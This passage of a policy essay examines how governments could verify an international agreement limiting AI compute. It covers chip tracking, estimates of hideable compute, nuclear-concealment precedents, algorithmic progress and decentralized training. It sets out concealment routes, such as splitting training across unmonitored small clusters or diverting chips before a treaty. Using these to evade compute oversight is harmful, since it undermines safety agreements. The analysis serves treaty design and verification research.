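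Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets compute, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues suggest measures including an international chip registry, mandatory reports from cloud companies, and physical limits on the connections between chips, though they did not all favor each idea. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in how governments regulate compute, but the paper also lists serious drawbacks.

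Chip smuggling is a strong objection to treating chips as detectable and excludable. All four properties hold for a large data center, but a single server in a warehouse is hard to find, and its holder can pass it to a banned buyer. Supporters of this view can reply that export controls never included a proper registry. If every chip had a recorded owner and location from the day it left the packaging plant, and inspectors visited without warning, using dummy servers to fool them would be much riskier.

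In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because developers may learn to spread training across many sites. They describe two ways to track chips. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, which needs no new technology. Alternatively, chips could report their location by replying to servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device could reply in the chip's place, so this method depends on hardware that a hostile government cannot break into, and today's chips fall far short of that standard.

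Critics also argue that export controls destroy the concentration they rely on, because they give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Anthropic replies that China launched its main semiconductor programs years before the controls. That is true, but the controls surely made it more urgent for Huawei to replace foreign memory. So far the supporters have the better case, since Chinese production remains small. The objection is also weaker against a treaty than against export controls, because a treaty could cover Chinese factories too. Scher and colleagues would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today.

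Two more of the limits that Sastry and colleagues list are harder to address. Better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware needed to train a dangerous model, and some specialized models could be dangerous with very little compute. Counting chips would not reveal that someone was training a biological model on a few servers.

Compute controls could also threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs them. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend regulating only industrial quantities of compute and leaving small-scale computing alone. The looser proposals for an AI ban roughly fit that advice, but Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of just 16 H100s, which many universities and small companies own. Supporters of so low a limit have to argue that AI is dangerous enough to justify monitoring thousands of ordinary organizations.

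## Estimates of what a state could hide

A government that wanted to train AI in secret would have advantages that smugglers, poppy farmers and cryptocurrency miners lacked. It could close its airspace, edit its utilities' records and give orders to its own companies, and it could start preparing before it signed an agreement. Published estimates of the computing power it could keep hidden, all presented as rough, range from 10,000 H100-equivalents to nearly three million.

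### How many chips could stay hidden

Outsiders can usually find undisguised sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when a government is hiding its sites, nobody can fully rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They add that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment and that intelligence agencies may have methods that do not appear in open research.

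They expect a count of chips by owner to leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

A government could hide more than a million H100-equivalents, because it could also set aside chips known to belong to companies that have to obey it. The count is for the end of 2025, and the world has added a great many chips since. However, one government is very unlikely to hold all the untraced chips, since many of them must belong to small companies. A million H100-equivalents on one site would also draw around 800 megawatts, going by the ratio at Colossus 2 in Memphis, which would make the site one of the largest data centers in the world.

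If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, a government could not add to its secret stock after the agreement took effect. The critical period is therefore the year or two before the agreement is signed, when a government could move chips out of the records.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) assumes that the most likely violators are rich, capable states. It lists power grid analysis, informants and whistleblowers among the ways to find a secret data center. It also compares a 130-megawatt cluster, roughly 100,000 H100s, with the reactors on naval ships. A government with its own reactors might not need the public grid, so grid records alone could not rule out a secret data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that underwater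 sites are a comparatively unlikely way to hide a data center and are easiest to detect while crews are building and servicing them.

### The covert project in *AI 2040*

In July 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *Plan A* as the scenario *AI 2040*, in an attempt to estimate both how big a hidden project could be and what it could achieve. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. They put nearly all their chips in data centers that the other side can audit, and each assumes that the other will cheat as much as it can.

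In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports that the team expects auditors to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most of those chips are in very large data centers, and auditors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, say that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. These figures assume that governments and companies give auditors access to their records. Using only public sources, Epoch AI has located less than half of the world's AI compute.

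In a follow-up post quoted by a reader, the team estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. In one branch of the story, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has some 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research.

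These shares would look too low if the agreement started today. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China alone equals about 6% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so an inspector could not have told whether China had declared all its chips. But even the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, would be only 0.8% of a stock of 200 million. The team's estimate therefore depends on the stock growing about tenfold first, and on governments tracking the new chips much better than they tracked the old ones.

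The table shows how long each hidden stock would take to complete a forbidden training run if all its chips worked as one cluster at full theoretical speed. Real runs would be slower.

| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Where the figure comes from | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten, low end | 12 days | just over 3 years |
| 100,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten, high end | 28 hours | just under 4 months |
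| 500,000 | The project in the *AI 2040* story | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 1,000,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten, rough upper bound | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 1,500,000 | AI Futures Project, median | 2 hours | 8 days |

Any of these stocks could break the stricter limits within weeks. The forecasters still argue that a hidden project of this size could not overtake the legal ones. Their concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, faster and faster. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute slows this process sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio holds for the next tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of its rivals' research compute would be 36 times slower, or between 12 and 64 times at the ends of the interval. A year of the leading companies' progress would then take the hidden project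 a few decades, or about 12 years at the low end. This fits Alexander's report that the team expects a project with 1.5% of the world's compute to need more than a decade.

The calculation assumes that the hidden project uses the same methods as everyone else. Because that project can copy published algorithms but not chips, the scenario has the two governments hold back algorithmic progress and let the legal projects keep adding compute, so that the secret one falls further behind. Readers of the post objected that a government's researchers could rediscover the forbidden algorithms. One noted that, on a common estimate, a human brain does about as much computation as one H100. By that measure, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million minds if secret researchers found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, which nobody has done.

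The team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain. It lists open problems, such as whether governments can stop a hidden project from stealing a legal model's parameters, and how much the project could learn by training on a legal model's answers. Either method would let the project skip much of the slow work assumed in the calculation.

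The team also doesn't rely on satellites to find the project. By 2040 in the story, both sides are very confident that no secret project exists, because they have working lie detectors and can audit each other's AI systems without learning their secrets. Nobody has these tools yet. Without them, the team is less sure but still thinks others would very probably detect a project of this size.

In *AI 2040*, a hidden project has to compete with legal projects that keep improving. If a ban stopped all frontier training, the hidden project would be the only one advancing, and even a slow one would eventually be ahead. But far fewer chips would be in use under a ban, so a large secret cluster would stand out more, and its owner could not easily buy replacement chips. The AI Futures Project says that limiting compute directly would be easier to enforce than its own plan. It also takes seriously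 Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan's growing stock of chips is "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, governments could redirect all of those chips to the research it had held back.

### Secret nuclear facilities

Governments have hidden nuclear facilities from foreign intelligence agencies and international inspectors since the 1950s, so there is a record to compare with these guesses. The main known cases are:

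| Secret activity | How long it stayed secret | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's underground plutonium plant at Dimona | About 20 years, to 1986 | A technician gave photographs to a British newspaper |
| Iran's centrifuge program | About 17 years, to 2002 | An Iranian opposition group in exile |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 9 years, to 1991 | Inspectors after the Gulf War, with help from a defector |
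| Syria's reactor near the Euphrates | About 6 years, to 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building |
| Libya's centrifuge program | About 6 years, to 2003 | Western agents among its suppliers, and a seized shipment |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | About 3 years, to 2009 | Western intelligence agencies |
| North Korea's centrifuge hall at Yongbyon | About 18 months, to 2010 | The government showed it to a visiting American scientist |

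Five of the seven stayed secret for six years or more. The dates are mostly those of public exposure, and intelligence agencies sometimes knew earlier. For example, Western governments had been watching Fordow for some time before they announced it.

Satellites were of limited help. American analysts had noticed the Syrian building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for until they saw pictures of the inside. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty. Governments have also suspected nuclear work that was not happening. In 1998 American officials thought North Korea might be building a reactor inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but inspectors who went there the next year found empty tunnels. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of a nuclear program that no longer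 existed.

The table cannot include a facility that nobody has found. If some exist, secrets last longer on average than these cases suggest, and the chance of exposure is lower. South Africa, for example, built six nuclear bombs and confirmed this only in 1993, after taking them apart. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons program since the 1970s, but if South Africa had said nothing, historians might still be arguing about it. It is somewhat reassuring that no country has yet tested a bomb without others having suspected its program first, but a nuclear test is very hard to hide, whereas a government can test an AI model without anyone outside the building noticing.

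Nuclear programs differ from AI training in ways that cut in both directions:

- **Power.** A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year needs something like 100 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred H100s. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need around a thousand times more.
- **Traces.** Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect years later. In 2003 they found traces of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran that Iran had thoroughly renovated before letting them take samples. Chips leave nothing comparable behind.
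- **Time.** A bomb program usually takes many years, during which someone may talk. A training run takes weeks or months once the site is ready.

The comparison depends most on how long a site must stay hidden. If outsiders had a steady 10% chance each year of exposing a secret site, they would expose it within ten years about 65% of the time, but within six months only about 5% of the time. The nuclear record is therefore fairly encouraging for detection if a hidden AI project needs more than a decade, as the AI Futures Project thinks, but discouraging if it needs only as long as one training run. In practice the chance probably isn't steady, because construction and purchasing are the most exposed stages, and a site that has survived them may stay hidden much longer.

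Human sources exposed more of these facilities than any sensor did. Scher and Thiergart also rate whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective, and note strong precedents for both. But Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowing cases and found retaliation in 57% to 67% of them and career damage in 43% to 57%. Only 13% of whistleblowers reported anonymously. Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who revealed the Dimona plant, spent 18 years in an Israeli prison. Iraq's program stayed secret for most of a decade even though it employed thousands of people, and a small AI site would have far fewer people who could talk.

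Agreements with inspections have a better record than unaided spying. Baker (2023) reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, governments could reduce the difficulty of verifying AI limits to about that of problems they have already managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation includes developing ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets and setting up an initial inspection system that governments could quickly extend. The main warning is Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that enriched uranium elsewhere while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. In response, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs those inspections, sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

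### How much certainty is enough

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The inspections were meant to settle cases in which seismologists could not tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government had made a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, of which they went on to carry out more than a thousand.

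Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that an AI agreement could fail in the same way. "We will not prove the negative," he writes, since no inspection system can show that a country has no secret project. Trying to get closer to proof can make agreement harder, because inspectors who check a data center may also learn how a company trains its models or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. Governments therefore limit what inspectors see, which leaves some doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would reveal still more secrets. Better AI tools for analyzing the data don't break this cycle, because they also make inspectors better at spying.

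Opponents of a treaty can always find a possible way to cheat. In the test-ban debate they pointed to a real technique, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. They assumed that a cheat would find the right geology, build the cavity and leave no other evidence. Supporters replied that all this would be very hard, and measurements could not settle the dispute. Daley expects the same argument about undeclared training runs, and suggests that the parties agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for and publish the uncertainty in the results. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods that later went into the verification system for the comprehensive test ban, far longer than AI governance has.

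In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and James McKeon, who both work on nuclear policy, also warn against planning for the worst case. They argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time, rather than to account for every gram. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. For material that is ready to use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect a loss within about a month. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, similarly told the Senate in 1988 that verification was good enough if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side any benefit from it.

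This standard is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what would count as a significant violation. The strictest proposed limit on training is a thousand times lower than the loosest. People who want a very low limit believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people who build it, so even one successful violation would be too many. For this reason, the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. An arms-control treaty can tolerate a few hidden missiles when each side has thousands, because they would not change who wins a war, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might do as much harm as a hundred of them.

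That argument is correct about the stakes, but it does not show that a small violation is likely to succeed. A hidden site with 100 H100s could exceed the strictest limit within about a year, but it would produce a much weaker model than those people already use every day. A low limit guards against the possibility that better methods will soon make such a run dangerous. Tolerating some hidden chips makes sense only while a dangerous system needs a very large number of chips or very many years to train.

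Daley and Panda worry that governments will demand so much certainty that they never sign an agreement, leaving training unlimited, while supporters of strict monitoring worry that governments will sign a weak agreement and stop paying attention. On the evidence so far, a partial agreement looks like the better choice against a race between large, visible projects, because it would cover most of the world's compute and leave hidden projects with far less. It would probably offer little protection against a small group that had discovered a much more efficient way to train.

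Daley adds that the bargain only works if both governments prefer warning to surprise. If the leading country expects a short lead in AI to become permanent, it has little reason to let anyone watch. Warning must also come early to be useful. Inspectors who expose a half-built enrichment plant can still prevent a bomb, and so can air strikes, as Israel showed in Syria. Inspectors who find an AI site after the run has finished may find only the chips, because the finished model fits on a few hard drives and the government could already have copied it elsewhere.

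## How long large-scale training stays visible

A forbidden training run needs a smaller site every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute and newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The estimates of what a state could hide don't account for this. If research continues at recent rates, within one to three years a developer could probably use a 10-megawatt site, the smallest that satellites reliably pick out, to match a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. Training to today's standard should therefore become steadily easier to hide. Frontier training should stay easy to see for as long as companies are free to race, because the sites that train the best models are growing.

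### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers make algorithmic progress in many ways, such as designing models that learn more from each example, choosing and cleaning training data better, and finding better settings for the training process. Analysts usually express the combined effect as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year.

Estimates differ widely on how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an older estimate that the requirement halved every eight months, or about 2.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. A forum post, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), gives a guess of 4.5-fold after allowing for progress outside pre-training. *The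 Closing Window* lists estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had an unusually long record to work with. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama family, because Meta trained those with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore keep capability the same and divide the compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

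Ho and colleagues give a wide range, from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold, mostly because they had only three Llama generations with four models each. Two generations imply 4-fold or 5-fold progress and the third implies 20-fold, for reasons they could not explain. When they looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

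These rates come mostly from large models and may not hold for small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in bigger runs. Compute budgets were growing about 4-fold a year, so much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas may have been the effect of scale. If this is right, a ban that kept every run small would slow progress.

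An experiment with very small models is consistent with slower progress at that scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Over that period, better data cut the compute requirement 12-fold and better model methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But they used only public methods, tested the models on fairly easy questions and left out post-training, so the yearly rate is probably higher for a well-funded developer.

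### Signs of faster progress in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence of a recent acceleration. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 5 means that on average the model is as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Pachocki also released the perplexity of OpenAI's own models, measured after pre-training.

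In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the pre-training loss, or logarithm of perplexity, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would suggest a slowdown instead.

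The evidence is thin because it covers 13 models from one company and a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artifact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), though the blog's writer, Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts that it is. Ord also pointed out that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better than they are on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the perplexity of 19 models whose parameters anyone can download, and found that the choice between code, web pages and other text made little difference. That answers Ord's objection about code for those models, and probably for OpenAI's.

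Much of the acceleration may have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits OpenAI's figures, which show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, followed by steep improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. A company that is catching up will progress quickly for a while and then return to roughly its old rate.

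Even a real and lasting acceleration would not be enough to calculate a new rate of algorithmic progress, because both larger training runs and better methods lower perplexity. To separate the two effects, analysts would need to know how much compute each model took to train.

Outsiders might also learn quite late that AI progress has sped up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki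 thinks a burst of new training methods, partly discovered by AI, could come as early as 2027.

Perplexity also doesn't capture gains from post-training. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, a gap of more than a year of progress at the pace of the leading models. Ivanov estimated that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores still rose 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best downloadable models (range 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a freeze on pre-training would at best halve the speed of progress.

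Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits on perplexity. Such a limit would apply to the finished model, so governments would not have to lower it whenever methods improved, as they would with a compute threshold. But inspectors can measure perplexity only if a developer hands over the model, so a limit would do nothing about a hidden site. In Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) adds that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. Developers could also game the measure. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable.

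### Better chips

New chips do not change the FLOP needed for a run, but they let a smaller building supply it. A 2025 estimate put the improvement in arithmetic per watt at about 1.6-fold a year, but recent data centers suggest this is too high. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 830 watts of power for computing per H100-equivalent, while a server full of H100s needs about 1,300 watts per chip. That is a 1.6-fold gain between two generations of Nvidia chips that went on sale about two years apart, or roughly 1.25-fold a year.

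A hidden site would get no benefit from these improvements if an agreement tracked every new chip.

### A worked example

Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100s at a 10-megawatt site and runs them at 40% of their theoretical speed, which is normal for real training. Each chip then does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the site does about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 3 days, a run of 10^26 about 290 days, and a run of 10^27 8 years.

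The largest training runs are probably now near 10^27 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put them above 10^26 at the start of the year and says compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year.

A developer would be unlikely to plan a secret project around an eight-year run. In 180 days the site could do 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP in that time only if the compute required fell 16-fold. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the wait is log 16 divided by log r, or about a year and a half when r is 6. The table gives the wait in years for several published rates. Its last two columns give the wait until a developer could match the same model without exceeding the two lowest limits in the proposed bans.

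| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | 10 MW site, no new chips | 10 MW site, chips improve 1.6-fold a year | Fits under 10^25 FLOP | Fits under 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 4.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | *The Closing Window*, low end | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
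| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 60-fold | *The Closing Window*, high end | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Six-fold is a reasonable single guess, but any row of the table could be right. The rate of algorithmic progress affects the wait far more than new chips. The figures are also based on the assumptions that the hidden project learns every new method as soon as anyone finds it, by reading papers or stealing secrets, and that the methods work as well in a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP as in one of 10^27. If either assumption is false, the wait is longer.

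### What this does to low thresholds

The lower a compute limit is, the less outside observation helps to enforce it. A hundred H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days, and satellites can't find a site that small, so enforcing the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues already depends on chip records, informants and inspectors. The proposals with a limit of 10^27 FLOP can rely on satellites for now, but that limit permits more capable models every year as training methods improve. If training becomes 6 times as efficient each year, a developer who stays under the limit a year from now could train a model that would take 6 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods.

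*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its strict limit at 10^24 FLOP, below the level at which its drafters expect danger with current methods, which leaves room for some algorithmic progress. That room could disappear quickly. OpenAI used about twenty times the limit to train GPT-4. If algorithms become 6 times more efficient each year, a twenty-fold gap closes in under two years. GPT-4 was released more than three and a half years ago, so a developer could probably now train an equally good model without exceeding the limit.

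Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and test the resulting models, partly to measure how much progress continues despite the ban. This is sensible, because governments could then use evidence rather than guesswork when lowering the limit. But if they had to lower it 6-fold every year, it would reach 10^22 within three years, and many university clusters would then be big enough for runs that exceed it.

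*The Closing Window* describes a worst case in which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and controls on compute no longer work at all. A good gaming card can do roughly 10^21 FLOP in a year, a millionth of 10^27. The gap would close in a little under eight years if training methods became 6-fold more efficient each year, and in more than twelve if they became 3-fold more efficient. Extrapolating that far is hardly better than guessing, especially if methods improve more slowly for small runs.

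Developers can also get more out of a model without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three ways to do this. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a better model's answers and can nearly match it with much less compute. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. The separate limit that Scher and colleagues put on post-training covers large-scale fine-tuning, but a training limit can't cover the extra time spent on answers.

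### Decentralized training

AI developers trying to hide a training run could divide it among many ordinary-looking buildings, much as cannabis growers under pressure moved from open fields into several rented houses. A run on 100,000 H100s might be split into a hundred sites of 1,000, each needing as much cooling as a hospital or a supermarket.

DiLoCo, a family of training methods from Google DeepMind, reduces the need for fast links between chips. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites exchange and merge only the overall changes before continuing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a recent version that keeps running when one site breaks down. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers used this version to train a model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to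 5 gigabits per second. The training run needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data center.

The main public runs over long distances are:

| Run | Parameters | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants around the world |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Sites in four US regions |
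| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone who wanted to join |

The largest of these training runs, described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), took place over ordinary internet connections. Its developers report that the model is broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in centralized clusters.

Covenant-72B was still a small run by frontier standards. Engineers estimate pre-training compute at about six FLOP per parameter per word fragment of training text. INTELLECT-1 trained on a trillion fragments, so it took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If Covenant-72B used about as much text, it took around 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the strictest proposed limit and less than 1/2,000 of 10^27.

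A scattered training run could get similar scores but use more compute, which would make it less efficient. But a moderate loss of efficiency would not protect a ban for long. If scattering the work wasted half the compute, algorithmic progress of 6-fold a year would make up for the loss in under five months.

Model size may be a more serious obstacle to training across scattered sites. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, and sending one full copy over a 5-gigabit connection takes nearly an hour. Developers can compress what they send and send it less often, but this may worsen the results, and no public run has tested it at close to frontier scale. Training also requires chips, and spreading them across many sites makes them harder to find but does not increase the number that a government has managed to keep off the records.

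Decentralized training most threatens the strictest bans. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of fewer than 16 H100s unmonitored, but twenty clusters of 15 could together pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over three months without any one of them attracting attention. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, because each site in a DiLoCo run has to hold a whole copy of the model. Fifteen H100s have about 1.2 terabytes of memory, too little for a trillion-parameter model. The paper also suggests lowering the size at which monitoring begins, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. A competent operator could probably disguise the traffic, so the memory cap looks more promising, at least until smaller models become dangerous.

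### Trends that help inspectors

Frontier AI companies have so far used efficiency gains to build better models instead of smaller sites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if compute for the largest training runs kept growing 5-fold a year, developers in 2030 could use about 3,000 times as much as they do now. A forum commenter in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected single AI companies to have gigawatt campuses in 2026, and Colossus 2 has passed that size. No one can hide a gigawatt campus from satellites, and a company needs something on that scale to build the best model in the world.

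A hidden project would therefore fall behind companies that train openly. If the leading companies' compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 6-fold a year, a 180-day run today on the same 10,000 hidden H100s would produce a model about ten months behind the leaders. If the project learned every new method but got no new chips, it would fall nearly six months further behind every year. These estimates count only training compute. A project with few chips would also have less compute for experiments and for running its models, so the real gap would probably be wider.

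That advantage disappears if a ban stops the leaders. The hidden project would then need only the year and a half shown in the table to match their last model, as long as someone kept improving the methods.

Detection should get better too. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one small test of an image classifier in 2025, and AI systems that read images have improved since. Analysts could also automatically combine satellite pictures, thermal images and power records for every building in a country. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether smaller sites are hard to detect because of today's methods or because of a basic limit. Better tools might well help at 1 megawatt, but a 0.1-megawatt site may show nothing unusual from outside, however good the camera is.

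Better detection also helps for only a limited time. If inspectors became as good at finding 1-megawatt sites as they are at finding 10-megawatt ones, a hidden project would have to use a tenth as many chips. Six-fold algorithmic progress per year would make up for that in about 15 months.

### Limits on research

Satellites and inspectors cannot keep up with progress at that pace for long, so several proposals would restrict the research that causes it. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

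A ban on large training runs would not by itself stop algorithmic progress. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop each one. About half took less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much.

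Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, makes the fullest attempt so far to work out how governments could check each other's compliance with such limits. Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a halt to the development of superintelligence, so they have a reason to look for ways to make one work. Scher is nevertheless frank about the difficulties. The paper lists 28 methods, which fall into four groups:

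| Target | Examples of methods | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, international search warrants, sting operations | The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010 | Small experiments leave few traces |
| Known AI organizations | AI systems that check all code for banned research, resident auditors | US regulators have had inspectors living near and working at nuclear plants since 1978 | Someone has to make sure that the checker sees all the code and isn't fooled |
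| Declared chips | Review of training code for new methods, monitoring of what people ask AI models to do | Cloud companies look for unauthorized cryptocurrency mining | Useless for chips that inspectors do not know about |
| Spread of knowledge | Secrecy for the best algorithms, bans on AI that can do AI research | American law keeps nuclear weapon designs secret by default | Many algorithmic secrets are small and easy to pass on |

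Some of these precedents are weaker than they look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. American intelligence agencies require polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

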